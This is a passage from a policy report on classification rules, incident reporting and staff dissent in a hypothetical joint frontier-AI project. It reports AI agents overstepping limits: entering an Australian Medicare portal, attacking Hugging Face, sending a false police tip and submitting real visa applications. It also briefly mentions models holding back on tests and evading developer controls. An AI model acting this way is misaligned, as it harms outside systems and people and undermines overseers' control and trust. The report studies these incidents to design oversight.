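A safety researcher and someone from the oversight side should help draft the guide, because security staff alone will mostly see the first kind of harm. The project can also publish the guide with the sensitive lines removed, so that legislators know what kinds of information are kept secret.

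### The US classification order

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An authorised official must make the decision. The information must belong to the US government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

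The size of that damage determines the level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage to national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and one in significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must leave it unclassified.

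Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates and officials with a written delegation can make an original classification decision. A company scientist in the example project can't, so if she produces something she thinks needs classifying, she protects it and sends it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The official who classifies information must set a date or event that ends the classification. If the official can't set an earlier date, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for information that will stay sensitive for longer. The rules make narrow exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leak doesn't end the classification, so if someone posted the project's model weights online, its staff might still be unable to discuss them.

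Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The last ban matters in a project with three companies, because each would gain if classification kept a fourth out. These bans are hard to enforce, because the order gives nobody a right to sue and motives are difficult to prove. A person who requests a document under the Freedom of Information Act has a better chance of challenging its classification. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Exemption 1* explains that the exemption for secrets applies only to material that an agency has properly classified. However, judges usually accept the agency's account of the danger.

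Staff who hold the information can challenge a marking too. The order protects them from retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. Under the implementing rules, an agency should answer within 60 days, and the challenger can go to the panel if 120 days pass without a reply. At the example project's pace, the largest training run could grow by more than half in 60 days, so the project needs its own, faster process for challenges.

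The order doesn't cover a model that a company builds with its own money on its own machines. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no US agency has standing authority to classify private AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. But the order can cover the results of the government's own tests of a private model, because the government produces them. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could therefore lack access to the most detailed account of what its own model can do.

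### The other legal tools

Controlled unclassified information is US government information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The National Archives keeps the list of permitted categories, including weaknesses in information systems, export-controlled information and proprietary business information. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. Material a company creates for itself doesn't qualify, though a report it writes for the government may. Marking a document as controlled doesn't by itself exempt it from a freedom-of-information request.

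Congress created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Mark and Scher, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such data is "born secret", meaning that the law restricts it from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not anyone has marked it. The restriction has no automatic end date.

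A general-purpose model isn't Restricted Data, but one trained on a weapons laboratory's secret files might reproduce them, so the laboratory would have to treat that model's weights as Restricted Data. If a private model generated an unpublished bomb design for a user, the answer would arguably be secret as soon as it appeared on the screen, though no court has considered such a case.

Courts have barely tested the category. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 2025, Mark and Scher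 expected courts to apply the same test to a law classifying private AI research, and thought speculative risks probably wouldn't meet it. They also thought the constitutional right to free speech probably covers algorithms but not weights.

Contracts avoid most of this difficulty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former intelligence officer to submit his writings for review before publication. The staff of the example project can sign similar agreements when they join.

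The EU has four classification levels, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure would harm the EU or a member state. Access to Restricted information requires a briefing and a need to know but no clearance. National authorities issue the clearances required for the other three levels. The body that created a document controls its marking. A private developer can't classify its own model under these rules, but an EU contract or research grant can require a funded team to classify particular results.

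Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no time limit, but it doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently. The owner also remains free to publish or sell the information, so a government that relies on this protection needs the company's interests to stay the same as its own. US law protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime.

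*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes clearance-like systems inside private AI companies, with access granted on a need-to-know basis. It is an open question how far the government could lawfully extend its own vetting into private employment.

| Tool | Model made by a company alone, with its own money | Model made by the example project |
|---|---|---|
| US classification order | No | Yes, if a leak would damage national security |
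| Controlled unclassified information | No | Yes, where a law or government-wide policy provides for protection |
| Restricted Data | Only content on nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Only content on nuclear weapons or nuclear material |
| EU classified information | No | Only for work under an EU contract or grant that provides for it |
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes, for whatever the companies own |

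The difference between private and joint work now has practical consequences. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If a company makes such a discovery on its own, the government can ask it to keep quiet, negotiate a contract, or impose a secrecy order if the company applies for a patent. If the example project made the same discovery, an official could classify it within hours.

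### Ten items from the example project

The markings and periods below are illustrative.

| Item | Harm if it leaks | Harm if overseers or safety researchers lack it | Marking | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | A thief can run it without safeguards | Nobody independent can test the project's claims | Secret | When openly available models match it; ten years at most |
| Methods a company brought | The company loses its lead | Testers may not understand why a model fails | Trade secret | When the company publishes |
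| Methods the project develops | Rivals train stronger models for less | Fewer people can spot a flaw | Secret if the method at least halves training computation; otherwise controlled unclassified | Two years |
| Detailed dangerous-capability results | Attackers learn what works and which safeguards fail | Auditors can't check the conclusions | Secret | When the project has fixed the weakness; ten years for weapons |
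| Conclusions of those tests | Attackers learn where to look | Ministers and legislators can't judge the danger | Controlled unclassified | 90 days |
| Safety methods | Attackers may find ways around some of them | Other developers build less safe models | None | Not applicable |
| Incident reports | Attackers may use a weakness before the project repairs it | The same accident happens elsewhere | Controlled unclassified, with a Secret annex if needed | 90 days after the repair |
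| Compute use | Rivals can guess the size and timing of the next model | Overseers may miss a training run | Controlled unclassified | Six months |
| Security arrangements | Thieves learn where the defences are weak | Auditors can't tell whether the defences work | Confidential | When the project replaces them |
| Spending | Suppliers learn what their competitors charge | Legislators can't control the budget | None, though prices in bids stay trade secrets | Not applicable |

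The row on the project's own methods was the hardest to settle. Marking all research code Secret would require clearances for 600 people, compared with 60 for the weights. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, so the marking would also bar the 180 foreign nationals in the earlier illustration from their own work. The guide therefore reserves Secret for methods that at least halve the computation needed for training. The project can keep these methods in separate files open to a few dozen people. Methods become two and a half times as efficient each year, so halving the computation equals about nine months of progress.

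Safety methods carry no marking, but some of them also make models more capable. Training on human preferences, which researchers developed partly for safety, did much to make chatbots commercially useful. If a new safety method also halved training computation, the drafters would have to apply the stricter row and consider publishing the part that concerns safety.

The row on compute use shows why the guide needs to cover collections of information. One day's electricity reading reveals very little, but a year of daily readings might reveal every training run. The US order allows officials to classify a compilation when it reveals something that the separate pieces don't.

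A marking limits who may see an item but doesn't entitle anyone to see it, so beside each row the guide needs a list of people who must receive the item anyway. For example, the auditors must receive the weights, and the other companies' safety teams must receive detailed test results. US officials must presume that disclosing material from the allied government would do damage, and they must protect it at least as strictly as the ally requires. If the ally gives its safety research a high marking, the project can't simply lower it, so the ally should agree to the guide before it sends anything.

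### If the model is to be released openly

EUROPA's weights and architecture will be public, so markings can protect them only until release. The table shows how the entries would change for an open project with the same kinds of information. Safety methods and spending stay open throughout.

| Item | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret, so that no copy gets out before the tests are complete | Public |
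| Training methods | Trade secret | Public, as far as the project has promised that others can reproduce the model |
| Detailed dangerous-capability results | Testers, the board and national authorities only | Public, except working instructions for attacks or weapons |
| Conclusions of those tests | Shared with authorities before anyone decides on release | Public on the day of release |
| Incident reports | Shared with authorities at once | Public at once, because the project can't repair other people's copies |
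| Compute use | Commercially confidential | Public |
| Security arrangements | Confidential, mainly to prevent tampering with the model | Mostly public |

When a project releases its model's weights, most of the secrecy disappears, but the test results matter more because the project can't later withdraw the model, as a closed project can. It has to discover anything alarming before release, so outside testers need the weights and detailed results while both are still secret. Keeping the results secret is less useful after release, since an attacker can download the model and run the tests himself.

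The guide must also cover a model that proves too dangerous to publish. The row on weights would then have to return to the closed project's rule, which a European consortium might be able to enforce only through trade-secret law unless its grant already allowed for classification. CFG, the think tank that supported a European frontier laboratory, wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive and dual-use research in-house, with careful oversight. A laboratory that promises open science would then need a closed section and a rule for moving results between its open and closed sections.

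### How much governments over-classify

Official reviews have found for more than fifty years that the US government classifies too much, although their figures measure different things. The review closest to AI research is also the oldest, carried out in 1970 by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department. The task force estimated that the department could cut its classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent if it classified less and for shorter periods. It thought such information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and considered one year more realistic. These estimates were the judgement of experienced scientists and weren't based on a sample of documents.

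In 2004 a senior Defense Department security official, pressed by a congressional committee, estimated that about half of classified information was over-classified. Better evidence came two years later, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, checked 1,353 historical records that agencies had removed from public shelves. It judged that 24 percent clearly should not be secret and that another 12 percent were questionable.

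The interagency appeals panel has released additional text in roughly seven of every ten documents it has ruled on. In those cases, a second set of officials disagreed with the agency that had refused to release the text. The figure isn't an error rate for government documents in general, because people appeal only when they expect to win and many of the appealed documents are old.

In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to examine their own departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the sample it reviewed contained errors and that staff misunderstood the rules, but found no sign of widespread misclassification. The volume of classified information at the Defense Department is still growing,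 and the department introduced a new system to manage it in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

Incentives probably explain much of the problem. An official who marks too little may cause a leak and lose her career. The order also penalizes wrongful classification, but colleagues seldom notice an unnecessary marking. In the example project, someone from another partner could check 200 marked documents each year. This would give the board an error rate and give staff a reason to think before copying a marking.

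### The nuclear precedent

Scientists began nuclear secrecy before the government did. In 1940 physicists in the United States, prominently Leo Szilard, withheld several papers from publication. One reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote an account by Arvin Quist, a classification specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American result. Some historians think the secret mattered less, because they believe the German army rejected pure graphite over its cost. The secret was very narrow, and the few people who kept it knew exactly what harm they feared.

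General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, went much further and divided the work into compartments, so that people knew only what their own jobs required. This became dangerous at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a memoir that Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, sent him to warn them, and that army officers had to decide whether he could tell the plant's engineers the reason. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had told him to say that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers knew. The officers let him explain, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

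Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. His estimate needs some caution because no one can check it and he had quarrelled with Groves for years. Groves thought that compartments helped people concentrate on their own tasks, but he made an exception at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientists discuss the whole problem at regular meetings. An AI project could make the same exception for its safety teams and let them see the work at all three companies.

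The government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, the project's director. Smyth and his colleagues included what scientists already knew or could easily work out, along with what citizens needed to know to understand the new weapon. They left out most of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the construction of the bomb. The report was also in effect a public classification guide for former staff, since Groves warned in the foreword of severe penalties for disclosing more than it contained.

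The Smyth Report also informed the Soviet Union, which printed a Russian translation in 1946, although Soviet spies had already supplied far more. The first American printing mentioned that waste products had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, Washington. The bookshop edition omitted that sentence, and Soviet readers noticed. A project that edits a published report should assume that somebody will compare the versions.

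Mark and Scher describe how Congress loosened nuclear secrecy somewhat in 1954, allowing industry to use more nuclear research and replacing the old test for declassification with one of "undue risk". Congress meant the change to encourage nuclear power, and it shows that there must be a way to declassify even secrets that have no expiry date.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails in several ways. A state that stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed years and enormous factories to make the plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Protecting AI therefore depends more on secrecy, but secrecy protects it for less time, because a bomb design stays useful for decades while competitors may discover a training method within a year or two.

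Two experts quoted by Gibbons point out that nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose model. Millions of people use AI models for ordinary work, and a method that makes them cheaper helps tutors and hospitals as well as hackers. Classifying a method therefore does society more harm than classifying a bomb part did. Specialists also still disagree about what a given model can do, whereas officials could demonstrate what a bomb did by exploding one. Settling that disagreement takes more people than a secret programme usually lets in.

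### Broad or narrow secrecy

Supporters of broad secrecy start from the risk of theft. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, though Daily Sabah noted that Reuters couldn't verify the report. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says a presidential memo in June had already told US agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. If defences are weak, it seems prudent to limit what thieves can find. Keeping a method secret also lets officials publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

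Secrecy can also do irreversible damage. If a model escapes because nobody outside one compartment saw the fault, declassifying the report later won't undo the harm. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a national project that would keep advanced models from spreading as having a low risk of misuse but a high risk of losing control of the AI. Classifying information too broadly can also weaken protection for the few things that need it most. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the markings seriously.

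The main argument for narrow secrecy is that outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can see. Belfield wants an allied project under very strict security but concedes that secrecy can leave facts and policies without enough debate. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that governments don't use secret tests to approve medicines or cars. But it defends some secrecy about AI tests because the tests give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

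The White House has kept its framework for testing private models confidential. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that it publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the test methods classified. US export rules have worked like this for decades, with public limits on the strength of encryption and the performance of computer chips.

Companies can aim just below a public threshold. After the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions that fell under the limits, and the government had to tighten the rules a year later. Because the limits were public, though, people could see what Nvidia had done and argue about the remedy. If a threshold were secret, a company that guessed it could do the same thing and few people would know.

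Much of the dispute depends on how soon rivals would discover a secret for themselves. The example project could measure this by having a clerk record how many months it had kept each marked method secret when the method appeared in public research. If 12 of 20 methods appeared within 14 months, the two-year marking would be too long for most of them. If only one or two did, supporters of broad secrecy would have a better case for keeping the two-year marking.

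## Reports within the project and to the government

A classification guide controls who may see a finding, but it does not ensure that the finding reaches them. The example project also needs rules that require someone to write up the finding, name the people who receive it and set a deadline.

The drafters can work backwards from decisions by writing down, for each one, which fact it depends on, who is likely to notice that fact first, and how long the decision-maker can wait to learn it.

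The project should keep formal reports separate from everyday conversation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Engineers will send fewer messages if they fear that any casual one could become a legal notice, so the project should specify which form counts as a report.

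### Calendar, compute and capability

A reporting trigger is an event, date or threshold that requires the project to report. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three for a government-led project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report each time effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list.

The calendar trigger is the simplest, and it captures changes that nobody thought to list, such as the departure of half the security team. But a fixed interval covers more progress when development speeds up. At the example project's pace, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold in a quarter. If growth accelerated to a hundredfold a year, it would grow 3.2-fold in a quarter.

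A compute trigger automatically requires more frequent reports when effective compute grows faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a report is due whenever it has grown by a factor of k, the number of reports a year, n, satisfies kⁿ = g, so n = log g / log k. The table applies this formula to the example project, where g is 10, for three values of k. Hastings-Woodhouse found all three values in company safety frameworks in 2025, though companies revise these documents often.

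| Growth that triggers a report (k) | Company using it, as of 2025 | Reports a year | Months between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 6 | Google DeepMind | 1.3 | 9.3 |

If k were 4 or 6, quarterly reports would outnumber compute reports. The example project sets k at 2, which results in about 7.3 routine reports a year. When two reports fall within three weeks of each other, the project can use one report for both purposes.

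The calculation depends on an estimate of how much the project's algorithms have improved. If staff counted only raw computation, which grows fourfold a year in the example, they would send two compute reports a year instead of 3.3. The people who estimate algorithmic progress can therefore delay a report by underestimating their own progress, so someone outside the training team should check the estimate.

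Effective compute also grows in jumps from one training run to the next. Suppose the last model the project tested used one unit and the next run will use ten. The new run will pass two, four and eight units when it is 20, 40 and 80 percent complete. The project should pause at those points to test the model. If it tested only the finished model, it would send a single report, after missing three chances to stop the run.

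Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do because, as De Mooy notes, further training that uses little computation can change a model's abilities without crossing any compute threshold. The capability trigger covers such changes, provided the list specifies a test and a score for each capability. An engineer can tell when to report if the entry is "completes 20 percent of our 50 network-intrusion tasks without help", but "advanced hacking ability" is too vague.

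Earlier rules rarely went that far. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made companies notify the government of very large training runs and share their safety-test results. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. A developer that must report whatever it finds, but can choose its own tests, has a reason to test less carefully. The project's list should therefore require the tests as well as the reports.

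### Reporting well before the stopping point

Each listed capability needs a reporting threshold and a higher threshold at which work stops. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a significant buffer between them. In the intrusion example, the project might report when a model completes 20 percent of the tasks and stop work when it completes 50 percent.

Part of the buffer allows for measurement error. If a model's true success rate is 40 percent, the standard error on 50 tasks is about seven percentage points, so its score could easily fall between 26 and 54 percent. If the reporting threshold were 45 percent, the leaders might not hear of the capability until the day it appeared to cross the limit. Some models may also score below their true ability because the testers used them badly or because the models recognised the test and held back.

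The rest of the buffer gives people time to act. If the success rate rose by ten points with each doubling of effective compute, the 30 points between the thresholds would take three doublings, or about 11 months. The project could use that time to improve its security, warn the operators of electricity networks and prepare a decision on whether to continue. Capabilities don't always improve so smoothly, and a sudden jump could use up the whole buffer. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends very cautious reporting thresholds until researchers can measure these capabilities better.

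A low reporting threshold produces more reports, but an unnecessary report just takes some time to read. An unnecessary stop leaves expensive computers idle, so if one threshold triggered both a report and a stop, staff would have a strong reason to argue that the model hadn't reached it.

### Who receives what

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports on dangerous capabilities to the project's board, designated executive branch officials, an internal audit team, and a separate risk-monitoring team. Sending a report to several recipients at once prevents any one of them from suppressing it.

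*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different information with different recipients. Only the government would receive details of training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any, which suits the example project because none of its three companies would want to help its rivals without getting something in return. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since some safeguards also make a model more capable.

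They also list four qualities that a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the legal power to respond, and independence. Independence is difficult in a joint project because the ministry that funds the work usually wants it to succeed. The example project therefore sends its risk reports to a second government body that has no role in funding or running it.

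The schedule below is illustrative. Each deadline runs from when the trigger occurs, except in the rows on incidents and near misses, where it runs from discovery.

| Report | Trigger | Recipients | Form | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | End of the quarter | Board, internal auditors, risk team, funding ministry, second government body, allied government | Standard scorecard, even if nothing has changed | 15 days |
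| Compute | Effective compute doubles | As for the quarterly report | The same scorecard, with a forecast for the next doubling | 5 days |
| Capability | A model reaches a reporting threshold | As above, plus the safety teams of all three companies | One page of conclusions, with test records in a Secret annex | 24 hours |
| Urgent message | Imminent danger to people, infrastructure or the weights | Project leaders, minister, second government body, allied government | A few lines: what happened, what may follow, who is acting | 1 hour |
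| Incident | Theft, misuse, a failed safeguard or a model exceeding its permissions | As for the capability report, plus whoever owns an affected system | First notice, then a full account | 24 hours; 5 days |
| Near miss | An event that could have become an incident | Internal auditors, risk team, safety teams, second government body | Short standard form | 7 days |

Near misses belong in the schedule because they are more common than accidents and can expose the same weaknesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, although it found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

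Before the first incident, the project should agree on a common format for incident reports and decide what evidence to keep. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted both. An AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident if nobody saved the records.

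### Urgent messages

The US government set up the Critical Information Communications system (CRITIC) in 1959 to bring urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. According to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

The most detailed public description dates from 1979, so the system may work differently now. Any government official could then write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The agency's automated system sent the message to all recipients at once and gave it priority over less urgent traffic. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, in which contractors could also write messages. Contractors would need that right in the example project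 because the companies' staff will often be the first to see a problem.

The State Department also runs regular exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. The example project could give a test engineer an invented result each quarter and record when she recognises the danger, when she sends the message and when each recipient replies. The time she takes to recognise the danger is probably the most useful to measure. CRITIC made transmission much faster, but it couldn't help if nobody had recognised the warning or a manager had put off discussing it.

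Some dangers require a response in less than an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately by contacting one person on call. The employee would then send a justification to the compliance and risk teams within the hour, and a credible case would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. She concedes that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project. The alternative is to let staff request a halt and have the compliance team decide quickly. That works only if the danger develops slowly enough, and experts disagree about whether it would. The example project could allow an immediate halt of one hour, because an hour of lost computing is minor compared with the harm the halt might prevent.

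### Incident deadlines in current law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set different deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires reports "without undue delay".

| Rules | First report due | Recipient |
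|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office |

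The California periods come from a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and the New York period comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU code also calls for updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the event. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that California's law makes the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. California officials concluded that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on the AI company Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The governor has since ordered recommendations for a broader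 definition.

The EU has a related problem. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, but the Institute explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers a model that a developer uses only internally and hasn't placed on the EU market.

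The Institute recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as someone copying unreleased weights or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. An engineer can recognise these events more easily than a "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase in the current law. The example project's schedule takes the same approach.

A government-backed project can't rely on these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also displace state rules on incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, warns that if courts struck down the bill's reporting duties, its ban on state rules might survive. The partners should therefore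 write the deadlines into their master agreement.

### The Medicare portal delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the event. OpenAI hasn't said whether it also told the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

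One to three months passed before OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and it told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September. Whichever day in August it found out, that was too late to meet a 72-hour deadline or the EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. It would have met California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August. None of these rules requires a company to notify Australia, so the deadlines are used here only for comparison.

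The example project's schedule would have required a notice to the portal's owner within 24 hours of discovery. This would have removed nearly all of the second delay but none of the first. Every legal deadline in the table depends on when the developer discovers or learns of the incident, so a developer that checks its records less often gets more time to report. The Institute suggests adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

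For the example project, that could mean a weekly search of the agents' logs for contact with outside systems. If the search had caught the Medicare breach, the government would have heard about it within about eight days. A search can miss a breach, especially if the agent had legitimate reasons to use the internet. The project should also publish an address where outsiders can report strange behaviour, because a system's owner may notice an intruder before the project does.

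A second case shows the same weakness. During testing in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The company acted fairly quickly once it knew, but the police still criticised a delay of about two months. Hoefer also describes a model that, while testing a practice form for the US government, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. Nobody had attacked that model, so a reporting rule limited to hacks by outsiders would not have covered the event.

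### What Washington asked for in October 2026

Anthropic's disclosures reached the White House shortly after President Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that occurred before a model's release.

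The Force said that AI developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes the Force as saying that notifying people and repairing damage is "not optional" and is a critical national security duty. The Force also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It named no penalty for late reports. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, it also named no means of checking whether companies complied.

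At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force chose Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to build a system for the companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, two days after the meeting the Force's head, Jay Clayton, pointed to the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The recommendations are due in February 2027.

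The deadline "immediately" is demanding but vague, because it could run from the event, from its discovery or from the moment someone understands it. The Force also didn't define "incident" in its demand. Three federal agencies supplied a definition on 16 October in voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or its operator's limits on the task. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

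The guidance counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that obeys commands a hacker hid in a web page is acting under instruction. This distinction helps investigators separate model failures from attacks on the model, but it would be a poor way to decide what to report urgently, because staff may not know in the first hour whether an attacker was involved. The example project should report both kinds of action and determine the cause later.

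Under the guidance, developers should preserve the model's weights, tamper-resistant logs and the actions its safeguards blocked. After meeting any legal duties to report, developers may voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the National Security Agency and to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. De Mooy describes a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

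Candid reports can also expose a company to lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a good incident report to establish what the company knew and when. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of early, honest reports. US aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots report mistakes to NASA and can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was accidental and not criminal.

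A company could abuse such protection by reporting its own negligence to escape punishment for it. The example project can limit this by barring the government from using the report itself to impose a penalty under the agreement, while still letting it act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. Developers could also be given a financial incentive to report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a version of the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, suggests that developers pay a deposit in advance and recover it gradually as they report in good faith.

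### Staff who disagree

Some dangers don't trigger any scheduled report. For example, an engineer may think the tests are too easy, or that her manager has misread a result. Several US agencies have channels for such disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse divides them into channels that only inform leaders and channels that try to resolve the dispute, and she prefers the second kind for technical questions.

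Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. There, a panel of three people examines each formal dissent, called a differing professional opinion. Ideally the panelists have expertise in the subject and work outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal if the panel doesn't address the concern properly. She suggests that the AI project's internal auditors could serve on such panels.

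The example project would need a faster version, as it does for challenges to markings. Effective compute would grow by only about 9 percent in two weeks, so it seems reasonable to give the panel at most two weeks to explain in writing why it agreed or disagreed. If the dispute is about whether a run is safe to start, the run should wait for the answer.

Anonymity would also offer limited protection. Only 60 people can access the weights, and perhaps four ran the disputed test, so a manager could guess the dissenter's name even if a surrogate concealed it. The project therefore has to protect people who are identified as well as those who remain anonymous.

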